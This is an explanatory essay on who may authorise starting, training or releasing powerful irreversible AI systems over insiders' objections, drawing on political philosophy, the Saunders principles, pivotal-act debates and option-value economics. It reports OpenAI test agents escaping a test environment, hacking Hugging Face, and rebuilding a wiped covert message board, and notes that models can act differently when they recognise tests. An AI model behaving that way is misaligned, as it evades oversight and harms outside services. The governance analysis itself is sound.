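# Deciding to switch on a powerful, irreversible system when members of the project object

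## What is being decided, and who takes part

In November 2026, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), disagreed over whether their companies' strongest unreleased models could ever be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders thought the control problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

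A project has built a powerful system whose effects can't be undone. Using it could harm people outside the project, and some of those who know it best object. Somebody has to decide whether to go ahead, and how much an objection from inside should count. This problem is older than AI. The scientists who tested the first atomic bomb in 1945 faced a version of it, as did the builders of particle colliders and the managers of crewed space launches.

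### A chain of decisions

An activation decision is the choice to start, train further, use internally or release a system when doing so may have effects that nobody can undo. With a bomb or a rocket, there is a single moment of ignition, after which it is too late to object. Developers of AI models usually make a series of smaller choices over months rather than one final decision, and any of these choices may turn out to be the one that can't be undone.

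The run begins with pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large amount of data. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he gives two main reasons: better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better alignment (how far the model behaves as its developers intend). No incident had forced the delay, and the company treated starting pretraining as a choice.

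Continuing to train a model is also a decision. Much of a model's later training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

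The next step is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff used the unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding, generating data and work in which the model acts with some independence, and that the company had no plans to offer it to outsiders. A release can also happen in stages. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Giving more people access to those abilities later is another activation decision, though few people would call it a launch.

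The most dangerous step in this chain may come before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were still being tested broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) recounts. OpenAI has since written that it regarded internal deployments and reinforcement learning runs of frontier models as its highest-risk work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Amodei wants companies to assess risk before each training run and before internal use, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports.

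*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls AI companies' decisions, points out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of choices. By then, somebody has already decided which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Those choices look routine, so nobody calls a meeting about them, and a dissenter who waits for the meeting about the release may find little left to decide.

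### What "irreversible" means

A step is irreversible when nobody can undo its main effects by any acceptable means. In arguments, though, people use the word for at least three situations.

Some effects are physically impossible to undo. Nobody can revive the dead, reassemble an exploded bomb, or make a reader forget a dangerous recipe.

Other effects are reversible in principle, but undoing them would take more work than anyone will do. Publishing a model's weights is the usual example. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) summarises Amodei's argument that the developer can then no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. A government could in theory track down every copy, but only by searching a very large number of private computers in many countries. Supporters of open models see this loss of control as a benefit, because no single company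 can then dictate who uses them.

A step is hard to classify as reversible or irreversible when someone can undo it only while they still have the power to do so. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a successful reversal. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. It could do this because it still controlled the model and everything the model ran on. The agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) in the Hugging Face affair were harder to control. They had been exchanging messages between test runs that were meant to stay separate. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests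 restarting.

A project can also lose the ability to undo its decision without anyone choosing to give it up. Someone might steal the weights, or customers might come to depend on the system so heavily that no executive dares withdraw it. A manager who says "we can always turn it off" may be right today, while a dissenter who agrees about the system itself doubts that this will still be true next year. Turning a system off also doesn't undo what it has already done. Pausing some training for two weeks, for example, did not undo the hack of Hugging Face.

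Waiting can also do harm, some of which may be permanent. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A project may not regain a lost lead, and patients may die before a treatment arrives. So leadership can describe delay as irreversible too. Even if both choices are irreversible, they may not be equally bad, so the project still has to ask how large and how likely each loss is, and who would suffer it.

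### The parties and what they hold

Leadership is the person or small group with final authority inside the project, such as a chief executive or programme head. A dissenter is a member of the project who objects to an activation decision, privately, through a formal channel or in public. An oversight body is a board, committee, trust or regulator that reviews leadership's decision and may or may not be able to stop it. People outside the project bear much of the risk but usually take no part in the decision.

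Titles tell a reader little about who can actually affect the outcome. It is more useful to ask which of five things each party holds:

- Information: access to the test results, the incident reports and the internal arguments.
- A voice: the chance to speak before the decision falls.
- A vote: a share in the decision, which the holder can lose.
- A veto: the power of one person or body to block a decision that others favour.
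- Stop authority: the power to halt an activity at once, as opposed to advising that somebody halt it.

A veto prevents an action from starting, while stop authority lets someone interrupt it once it is under way. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that before a rocket launch, every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the countdown, even if the objector has not persuaded anyone else. On a Toyota production line, any worker can stop the whole factory by pulling the "andon cord", and nobody may punish the worker for it. A training run that lasts for months needs both powers, because someone who could have blocked it at the start may not discover a reason for alarm until week nine.

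People who have only information and a voice can advise leadership, but leadership can still proceed against their advice. The agreements that OpenAI signed with outside assessors in November 2026 show how extensive an advisory role can be. Under the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a six-person team from Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers, will spend four months inside the company and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms provide a good deal of information and a fairly strong voice, which is different from the power to halt a training run. A month before the agreements, Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that, as far as they could see, no laboratory had described who outside the company could stop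 anything.

People outside the project have even less say. OpenAI's leaders have said that society should decide how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed human intelligence. But their proposal doesn't give the public a vote, and according to a Greek-language report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it leaves open how anyone would enforce limits and what role governments might have.

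Even a binding power to stop a project can fail in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that a stop authority nobody has ever used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". Their example is the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse. FINMA voiced concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. The researchers would rather count the decisions that changed after a challenge than the number of stops, because frequent stops may only show that earlier checks were weak. A stop authority also depends on getting information in time. OpenAI engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but the company did not grasp its significance until an audit in July, so even a perfect stop authority would not have acted during those two months.

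### Objections of fact and objections of value

Members of the project may object on grounds of fact or value, and the two kinds of objection call for different replies. An objection of fact, such as "this will fail", concerns what the system will do and how likely that is. An objection of value, such as "we have no right to take this risk", concerns whether the risk is acceptable or whether the project may impose it, even if everyone agrees on the odds.

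Rosenbacke and colleagues report statements made by two Anthropic researchers in September 2026 that are nearly pure examples of two different things: an estimate of the risk, and an objection to imposing it on others. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. Better evidence could move that estimate up or down. Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". His phrase also contains an estimate, but its force comes from the fact that the lives at stake are other people's. Hubinger stayed at the company. A probability alone doesn't settle what anyone should do, so one person can hold a frightening estimate and keep working while another leaves over a smaller one.

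A rough way to tell a technical objection from one of principle is to ask the dissenter which test result would change their mind. An engineer who expects a part to crack can name one, but further testing will not answer someone who thinks no private company may risk strangers' lives based on its own calculations.

Even objections of fact seldom get a clear answer before the decision is due. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so the company's researchers rely on proxies, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The decision then depends on a question of value, which is who should bear the burden of proof. When the evidence is thin, the project goes ahead if the dissenter must show that the system is dangerous, and waits if leadership must show that it is safe.

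In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is a gamble with fixed odds. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model and on whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. That seems right, and it means that an employee who says a system will fail may be predicting what managers will do as much as how the system will behave. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. This promise responds to factual objections, and it makes stopping depend on what the company's leaders believe. It doesn't address the objection of an employee who accepts Amodei's estimate of the risk but denies that the company has the right to act on it.

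### Legitimacy, correctness and legality

Such disputes often won't be settled in the time available, so a project needs a decision process that the losing side has reason to accept. A legitimate decision has a claim to be accepted even by people who think it is mistaken.

*Political Legitimacy* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two ways scholars use the word "legitimacy". In the sociologist Max Weber's sense, an order is legitimate if the people under it have faith in it, whether from tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in its legality. In the normative sense, power is legitimate if it meets some standard of justification, whatever people believe. Employees' faith in an admired founder is legitimacy in Weber's sense, but it gives a stranger on another continent no reason to accept the risk of switching on the system.

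A legitimate decision can be wrong. The philosopher John Rawls held that political institutions can be legitimate but unjust, because legitimacy is a weaker standard than justice. Philosophers disagree more about whether a good result can make up for a bad procedure. Rawls thought just institutions are necessarily legitimate, but Philip Pettit thinks a state that imposes a just order in the wrong way is still illegitimate. Pettit's view implies that a chief executive who overrides every check to switch on the system, and turns out to be lucky, has still done something the others had no reason to accept. Fabienne Peter asks whether a democratic decision is still legitimate when it goes against what there is most reason to do, such as protecting people from climate change. In her hybrid account, legitimacy requires more than respect for the citizens' will.

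Legality is a separate matter, and in Weber's scheme it is only one of the grounds on which people accept authority. A company may obey every law and still face the complaint that the laws were written before anyone imagined the system. Having power is also different from having the right to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* draws this distinction for states, and it applies equally to whoever can switch on the system.

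Philosophers developed these ideas mainly for governments. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* extends them to other governing bodies, such as international agencies and municipalities, which issue directives to the people under them. An AI company exposes the public to a risk rather than issuing it directives, so applying the concept of legitimacy to the company requires a further argument. Even when authority is legitimate, Arthur Applbaum argues, it makes people liable to its power without creating a duty to obey. A dissenter might therefore accept that leadership was entitled to decide and still refuse to help.

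### What each kind of evidence can show

People can use moral and political argument to establish what would give somebody the right to decide, and to expose a position that contradicts itself, but not to predict whether a particular AI model will escape its test environment. Mathematical models show what follows from given assumptions, such as how the chance of a rash step grows with the number of people able to take it alone, or when it is worth waiting for more information. The probability of disaster has to be estimated separately, and if that estimate is a guess, any result that depends on it is also a guess.

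Experiments on groups can isolate causes in a way that history never does, for instance by giving some groups a dissenter and others none, but nothing the volunteers decide is irreversible. The records of physics and spaceflight projects cover decisions made with real stakes and under real pressure. However, there are few of them, and people remember them partly because of how they ended. This tempts readers to judge the decision by its outcome, even though a launch that went well may have been reckless. The records also can't include a catastrophe large enough to leave nobody to document it.

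AI companies' written rules show who formally holds a vote, a veto or stop authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a long-standing finding that organisations may adopt procedures that make them look legitimate without changing their daily practice. Records of actual disputes can help show whether companies follow their rules, but these records are lopsided. They reach the public through resignations, leaks and unnamed sources such as those Mills relied on, and an objection that quietly changed a decision may leave no trace. Laws and bills state most precisely what outsiders could do, but a bill that no legislature has passed is not evidence of how a regulator would behave when a company wanted to go ahead.

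## Arguments about who has the right to decide

People who argue over whether to switch on a dangerous system usually rely on one of four ideas about who may decide. The first is that leaders may decide because they hold the office and answer for the result. The second is that the people exposed to the risk must agree first. The third is that it doesn't matter who decides as long as the decision meets a strict standard of risk. The fourth is that only a public process, such as a vote in a legislature, can authorise the step. Many writers combine these ideas, but they can conflict. For example, a legislature may approve a reckless plan, and a project may meet a strict risk standard without anyone's permission.

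### Leaders who hold the office

Max Weber's 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* makes the classic case for giving the office-holder the final decision. An official who thinks an order is wrong should say so, but if the superior insists, he should carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. Weber thought the whole apparatus would collapse without this discipline. The leader, in turn, must take personal responsibility for what he does and never pass it to anyone else.

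One argument is that leaders should hear objections but make the decision themselves. An engineer who worries about one component doesn't see the budget, the legal advice or the state of a rival's work, and somebody has to weigh them all. If any one objector could stop the project, nobody would be responsible for the outcome, including the harm done by waiting.

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, quotes a letter in which Anthropic opposed creating a new state body to advise on such models. The company preferred to rely on legal liability, which would let honest sceptics ignore risks they don't believe in "at their own peril". Saunders, who had worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, replies that other people would be in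 peril too. He expects the first AI catastrophe to come from someone who miscalculated the risk or didn't believe in it, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to correct an honest mistake.

The argument from office also depends on leaders being able to answer for what they do. They can answer for some harms. In November 2025 seven families sued AI developers, accusing their chatbots of inducing psychosis and encouraging suicide, and a court can order a company to pay for such harm. But as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) points out, traditional insurance can't handle the extreme risks of frontier AI. The article proposes covering the gap with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. No bond would help if the disaster killed the people it was meant to compensate. Weber's argument is still a good reason to have one person make the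 final call inside a project, but it does little to justify letting that person risk the lives of people outside it.

### The consent of those exposed

The maxim "what touches all should be approved by all" comes from Roman private law, where it applied to guardians who shared the care of one ward. Medieval church lawyers extended it to councils and governments, and Edward I of England invoked it when he summoned Parliament in 1295. The maxim was easier to apply to the guardians, who were few and knew one another.

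Democratic theorists turned the maxim into the all-affected principle. Robert Dahl, in *After the Revolution?* (1970), held that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Robert Goodin later pointed out that nobody knows whom a decision will affect until somebody has made it, so a consistent version of the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He concluded that virtually everyone in the world should have a say on virtually everything. That conclusion fits a system that could kill people in any country, even though it seems absurd for a town's parking rules.

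Having a say is weaker than having a veto, since a voter can be outvoted. If consent means that each person must actually agree, no project with worldwide risks could go ahead, because one refusal among eight billion people would block it. Infants and future generations couldn't give consent. A developer might try to buy consent by paying people in advance, because compensation would be worthless once everyone was dead, but some people would refuse at any price.

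T. M. Scanlon's test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) doesn't require anyone's actual consent. He holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Applying the test means comparing the strongest complaint any individual could make against a principle with the strongest any individual could make against the alternatives. Small benefits to many people therefore don't add up to outweigh a grave loss to one.

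Suppose a principle allowed a company to put everyone at some risk of death whenever its leaders expect large benefits. A healthy person who will see little of those benefits has a strong complaint against the principle, but a dying patient whom the system might cure has a strong complaint against forbidding the risk. Philosophers disagree about how the probability of harm should affect such complaints. Johann Frick argues that we should judge people's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed, because otherwise a tiny chance of killing one child would rule out a vaccination programme that is a good bet for every child in it. On Frick's view, much depends on whether the people who bear the risk also stand to gain.

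Scanlon's test explains Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic better than any estimate of the odds could. Its practical weakness is that leaders who apply it in private have to imagine strangers' complaints, and they have an interest in imagining weak ones.

### A public decision

Jeremy Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) suggests why imagining those complaints isn't enough. Waldron argues that people disagree in good faith about justice and rights, as well as about how to achieve shared aims. Majority voting gives each person's judgement equal weight, while letting a smaller group decide gives its members' judgement more weight than everyone else's.

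There is no agreed limit on how much risk a company may impose on the public, so a company that sets its own limit is deciding the disputed question itself. A public process can settle the question in a way that binds people who disagree with the outcome, which requiring each person's consent can't do. Saunders appeals to this idea when he urges the public to demand a say in such decisions. He calls representative democracy imperfect but the best available check on individuals willing to impose risks on everyone else.

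No legislature represents everyone whom such a system could harm. California's voters, for example, can't consent on behalf of people in Kenya. A legislature may also be slow, badly informed or wrong. Waldron's argument concerns who should settle a disagreement, so a system that a legislature approves could still be dangerous.

### A strict standard of risk

Richard Arneson argued in 2003 that democracy is justified only because, and only where, it leads to better outcomes than the alternatives. On his view, nobody has a right to a share of power for its own sake. By the same reasoning, one careful engineer who correctly judges a system safe has a better claim to switch it on than a large majority that wrongly judges it unsafe has to keep it off.

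This helps a dissenter by giving both sides something definite to argue about. But the people who measure the risk are usually the ones who built the system and want to use it. Saunders tries to deal with this by combining a demanding standard with rules about who applies it. He wants principles that limit the damage when the person following them is biased, misinformed or being manipulated. The principles apply to any "high risk decision", meaning one where there are reasonable arguments that an option carries some risk of disaster.

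Saunders's first principle is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow. That means informing the legislature, involving other countries when the risk is worldwide, and ideally finding out what the public thinks. A project may stop short of consulting more people when doing so would take too long, leak secrets to an enemy or add little. But Saunders says fear of leaks should rest on a specific threat backed by current intelligence, and adds that a project can ask outsiders about hypothetical cases well before they arise.

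Saunders argues that, at a minimum, some of those deciding must have no conflict of interest. He counts years spent building a system and making it safe as a conflict, along with money and power, because he thinks people who have done that work can't be trusted to think critically about how the system might go wrong. This is uncomfortable for dissenters because it applies to a company's safety staff as well as its executives.

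The second principle forbids imposing significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. The case for going ahead must count the costs to the rest of society, examine benefits as rigorously as risks, and go to independent reviewers. Saunders ranks the possible evidence for safety roughly as follows, from best to worst:

1. A mathematical proof that the harm is impossible.
2. A solid theory of the technology that gives precise estimates of risk.
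3. A safety case that the scientific community broadly accepts, together with testing.
4. Extensive tests that try to bring out dangerous abilities and fail.
5. Tests that reveal a danger, followed by a fix based on a deep understanding of the cause.
6. Tests that reveal a danger, followed by a patch for that particular behaviour.
7. A safety argument in which independent reviewers find serious holes.
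8. A safety argument that no independent reviewer has examined.
9. "Vibes", or impressions from limited use and guesswork.

Saunders thinks AI can't be proven safe because nobody knows how to specify the risks mathematically. He regards patching a fault without understanding it as unacceptable where the risk is catastrophic, since developers can't tell how many similar faults remain. OpenAI's agents rebuilt a message board after the company wiped it, which supports his view. Failed attempts to bring out dangerous abilities may also deserve a lower ranking as evidence of safety than he gave them in 2024, now that models can recognise tests.

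Saunders argues that the benefits should exceed the costs by a large margin. Benefits 1.1 times the costs would not justify a risky step, but benefits ten times the costs might, if the developers are confident their estimates aren't off by a factor of ten. He says a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom is likely too high, though he isn't sure where the limit should be.

The margin and the limit can lead to different decisions. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to eight million expected deaths. A tenfold margin would require benefits worth 80 million lives, and a developer that expects its system to cure most major diseases might well claim that much. The step would then satisfy the margin but probably exceed the limit. The limit also has to cover the whole series of decisions, because if a company takes a 1 in 1,000 risk a hundred times, and the risks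 are independent, the chance of disaster at some point is about 9.5 per cent.

The remaining principles deal mostly with competition, the excuse Saunders expects to hear most. He defines racing as doing something that would be bad for others because you think the world is better off if you win than if your rival does. He says anyone who races should write down in advance when they would stop, check how close the rival really is, compare the harm of losing with the risk of racing, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. He also says that power should not go to people whom nobody can hold accountable.

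### Replies to Saunders

Readers who discussed the principles online mostly agreed with their direction but doubted that they would work as written. One objected that a very broad authority tends to be confused and to settle on whatever everyone can accept. The reader argued that an organisation that tries to answer to "the public" may find its statements misunderstood, say less, and end up speaking only through its press office. This reader preferred a small group of trusted people who examine the organisation closely in view of a wider audience, as auditors and non-profit boards are supposed to. Another wanted more emphasis on informing the public and other relevant groups and less on obtaining their authority.

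The tenfold margin drew the sharpest criticism. One reader thought honest developers would almost never be able to act under it, but admitted that such a rule might still be a good one. Another suggested asking instead how many people without a conflict of interest had thought hard about the decision, how varied they were, and whether they agreed. This reader would accept going ahead if the safety case were public and researchers around the world broadly thought the precautions adequate, with only a small minority opposed who seemed unreasonable. The reader would not accept it if the only experts who had studied the case were company employees and about ten hand-picked government advisers.

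In the discussion, Saunders stopped applying the tenfold margin to percentage points of extinction risk. He suggested instead requiring about 95 per cent confidence that the step would do more good than harm, after allowing for one's own bias. He also conceded that he had been too idealistic about broad authority, but still asked whether developers were trying at all to include more people in the decision.

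His new standard is easier to meet in one dangerous respect, because a developer could be 95 per cent confident of a good result while believing that the other 5 per cent includes the end of humanity. It therefore needs a separate limit on catastrophic risk, such as the 1 in 1,000 he had suggested. That figure came from the first atomic test, where some scientists had worried about igniting the atmosphere. A reader corrected his history, pointing out that Enrico Fermi and others kept checking the calculations up to the day of the test, so they can't have regarded the question as closed.

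### What the builders may decide, and the Last Judge

All of these proposals assume that people will keep making decisions after the system starts. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2004) instead considers an AI so powerful that its builders would have no further part to play. It proposes that the AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where those improved wishes agreed.

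Under Yudkowsky's plan, programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He tests his rules by asking what advice he would give to terrorists who were building such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Since he wouldn't tell them to write in their own values, he concludes that he shouldn't write in his. He admits that the builders can't avoid all influence, because they still choose whether and how to hand the question to humanity.

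The programmers keep the right to refuse. Before the AI is set irrevocably in motion, they may abandon it, vote as a team to shut it down, or leave that choice to a "Last Judge", a person picked for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. Yudkowsky writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." A judge who could ask for changes could shape the future to their own taste.

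A judge who can only say yes or no to an AI can still steer its design if asked often enough. If the programmers design one AI after another until the judge likes the result, the judge has in effect chosen among them. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. Choosing one of three options gives the judge about 1.6 bits of influence (the base-2 logarithm of three), while choosing one of sixteen gives four. An employee with a veto over a release can similarly steer the project by offering to lift the veto in return for changes unrelated to safety.

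A Last Judge might also be horrified by a good outcome. Yudkowsky asked how an American from 1800 would react to the United States of 2000. Even many opponents of slavery would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He was therefore unsure whether the plan should include a judge, and thought the decision would have to depend on the theory of how to verify such a system. His general rule was to trust nothing until the people checking it could see that it worked better than they did. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later restricted the whole proposal to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals.

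Yudkowsky also wrote that saying no before the final step leaves humanity no worse off than it was. This is doubtful if a less careful project is close behind, a danger he took seriously.

### Acting for everyone when nobody else can

A dispute in 2022 concerned the "pivotal act", a single drastic step that would prevent anyone from building a deadly AI, such as using an advanced AI to disable everyone else's AI hardware. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Nate Soares (2022) conceded that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but argued that since none existed, the task falls to whoever is at "ground zero" when the moment comes. He denied that this entitles a small group to settle humanity's future. He argued that the group should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral growth.

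Some readers thought Soares had conceded too much. One argued that the aim should be good decisions, whatever the size of the group making them, and that humanity's wisest moves had rarely been worldwide collaborations. Another reader defended Soares, answering that in a perfect world everyone would have some say over major risks to their own safety, because people who can impose serious risks on others by themselves have poor incentives. A third didn't know of any person or group who could be trusted to give up absolute power. This reader wrote that most groups that seized power while promising to look after their subjects had abused it, and that well-meaning scientists might not be in charge when the time came.

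Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, had already argued that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. Rival laboratories would fear an attack and hurry their own work. Staff at the laboratory planning the act would start to see a new colleague with different opinions as an outsider who might betray the plan. When the system was ready, the team would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Critch accepted that humanity might need a way to shut down runaway AI, but thought AI developers were the wrong people to build it. He said they could instead show their evidence to influential outsiders, who might help to regulate the technology.

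Critics replied that this assumes the outsiders will listen, and that calling something the United Nations' job achieves little if nobody can persuade the United Nations to do it. Another reader objected to Critch's phrase "legitimate global regulatory efforts", because calling something illegitimate can blur separate complaints, such as that a medical test doesn't work and that a regulator hasn't approved it. Critch agreed and replaced the phrase with one about "a broader base of consensual actors".

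*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) proposed that many states and companies each install part of a worldwide defence against rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused.

Yudkowsky is right that spreading the work among many institutions doesn't make it harmless. But Soares's argument depends on three claims: that disaster will follow if the group does nothing, that the group's own act won't cause one, and that nobody with wider authority can act in time. The group judges all three for itself, and Critch gives good reasons to expect that by the time it does, it will have driven out the people most likely to disagree. The third claim is the easiest to check. If a company can delay a training run for six weeks, as Anthropic did, it has time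 to ask somebody else.

### What an insider's objection counts for

Suppose an engineer is the only member of a project to object to a training run. The project's leaders don't know whether she has misread a test log and the run is safe, or she has found a real fault that everyone else has missed.

Her objection is evidence that the run is dangerous. Suppose the project had put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, and that an engineer like her would object to 80 per cent of dangerous runs but only 5 per cent of safe ones. Her objection should then raise the estimate to about 1 in 630, which is over Saunders's limit. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how one credible objection can be enough to stop a project under a strict standard, even if the objector has no formal power. If leadership orders a check, a colleague rereads the log and finds either the fault or her mistake.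 If she was mistaken, the estimate falls again after a delay of a few days.

An objection based on values, by contrast, is not evidence about the size of the risk. At most, it shows that a well-informed person finds the risk unacceptable, which is relevant to Scanlon's test.

A right to block would let a member who objects stop the run without persuading anyone. This may save a great many lives if she is right, but it also lets her hold up a useful system for as long as she likes if she is mistaken, to the detriment of people who never chose her. It's hard to see why employment should give her that power when, on Yudkowsky's view, a programmer deserves no larger vote than anyone else. The best argument is that she acts as a trustee for people outside the project, who can't object to a danger they haven't heard of. But a trustee needs only enough power to bring the danger to somebody who can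 speak for them. That supports a right to hold the run until people without a stake in it have heard her reasons, not a permanent veto. A mistaken objection would then delay the system only for the length of a review, although the reviewers may still wrongly reject a correct one.

She may also refuse to take part. John Rawls used the term "conscientious refusal" for declining to obey a legal or administrative order for reasons of conscience, without necessarily trying to change anyone else's mind. Refusal needs less justification than a veto because it leaves others free to go ahead. She may refuse even if she turns out to be wrong about the log.

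The usual reply to a member who is thinking of quitting is that somebody less careful will take her place. In 1973 Bernard Williams gave the example of George, a chemist who is offered a job in a weapons laboratory and knows that a keener rival will get it if he declines. Adding up the consequences seems to show that George should accept. Williams thought this left out George's integrity, since each of us has a special responsibility for what we ourselves do. Saunders similarly thinks that leaving is the safest default for employees who are kept uninformed, excluded from power, or watching bad decisions go uncorrected. He hopes that he would have left the atomic bomb project, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did. He later added that the choice also depends on what else a person could do and how much influence they have, and that he wouldn't blame someone who thought it through and stayed.

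Resignation does little for the public, however, unless the project can't easily replace those who leave or they are free to explain why they left. The project loses a worker, and if the engineer is right, the faulty run continues without the one person who understood the fault. Saunders reports that many, or perhaps all, of the people who spoke up in one internal discussion against releasing OpenAI's most dangerous class of system have since left the company.

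### When each position lets a project go ahead

On Weber's view, leadership may overrule any number of dissenters after hearing them, as long as it acts within its authority and can be held to account afterwards. This covers most of what a company does, but not a step that could kill the people who would hold leadership to account.

If consent means actual agreement from each person, a project with worldwide risks may never go ahead. The all-affected principle would permit it after a fair decision in which everyone exposed had a say, but no such procedure exists for the whole world. Scanlon's test is easier to satisfy. It allows the project to proceed if no exposed person's complaint against going ahead is stronger than the strongest complaint anyone else has against waiting. The number of staff who object makes no difference under this test, but a single objector may settle the question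 by accurately describing the complaint of someone outside the project.

A strict risk standard can permit a project that every employee opposes, or forbid one that no employee opposes. Saunders's version requires that independent reviewers have examined the evidence, that the benefits clearly exceed the risks, and that the chance of catastrophe is well below 1 in 1,000. A project hasn't yet met this standard if nobody has investigated a credible factual objection, but an objection based on values to a risk within the limit doesn't stop it.

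Public authorisation can override both kinds of objection, but only if the public body knew about them. If a legislature approves a system without hearing that the project's own engineers expect it to fail, it has approved something different from what the company is about to do. Its approval also gives people in other countries little reason to accept the risk.

Soares would let a small group act without any of this authority, but only in an emergency that leaves nobody else time to act, and only to end the danger. An insider who says that there is still time, or that the plan does more than is needed to end the danger, disputes the group's only justification for acting. The group can't answer her by citing the emergency, and would have to show its evidence to someone outside the group who could overrule it.

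## Mathematical models of waiting, voting and vetoes

Showing the evidence to someone outside the group takes time, and leaders asked to delay will want to know what they would gain by waiting. In the 1970s economists worked out how to answer that question for roads, farmland and forests, and their reasoning applies to any irreversible step.

### What a year of study is worth

Suppose a project can activate a system today, with a 0.95 probability that it works and brings a gain of 100, and a 0.05 probability that it fails and causes a loss of 1,000. The expected value of activating now is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so a project that had to choose between now and never should go ahead.

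Now suppose that a year's study would reveal for certain whether the system is good, but would reduce the payoff by 10. The project would activate a good system and scrap a bad one, so waiting is worth 95 − 10 = 85. A study that detects only 60 per cent of bad systems is still worth doing. It leaves a 2 per cent chance of disaster, which lowers the expected value by 20, so waiting is worth 95 − 20 − 10 = 65.

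Option value is economists' term for the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea for land that could not be restored once developers had built on it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not risk-averse.

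Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the result as the difference between two quantities:

option value = E[max] − max[E]

The first term is what a project gets on average if it learns the truth and then picks the better option. In the example, it gains 100 from a good system and nothing from a bad one, which averages 95. The second term is what the project gets on average if it picks the option with the better average without learning the truth, which is 45. The option value before subtracting the cost of the study is therefore 50. This value can't be negative, because a project is free to ignore what it learns.

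Delaying activation for a study is worthwhile only if the study could change the decision. In the example, a study costing 10 must catch more than 20 per cent of bad systems to be worthwhile. If the study that catches 60 per cent of bad systems also led the project to scrap more than about 21 per cent of good ones, activating now would be better.

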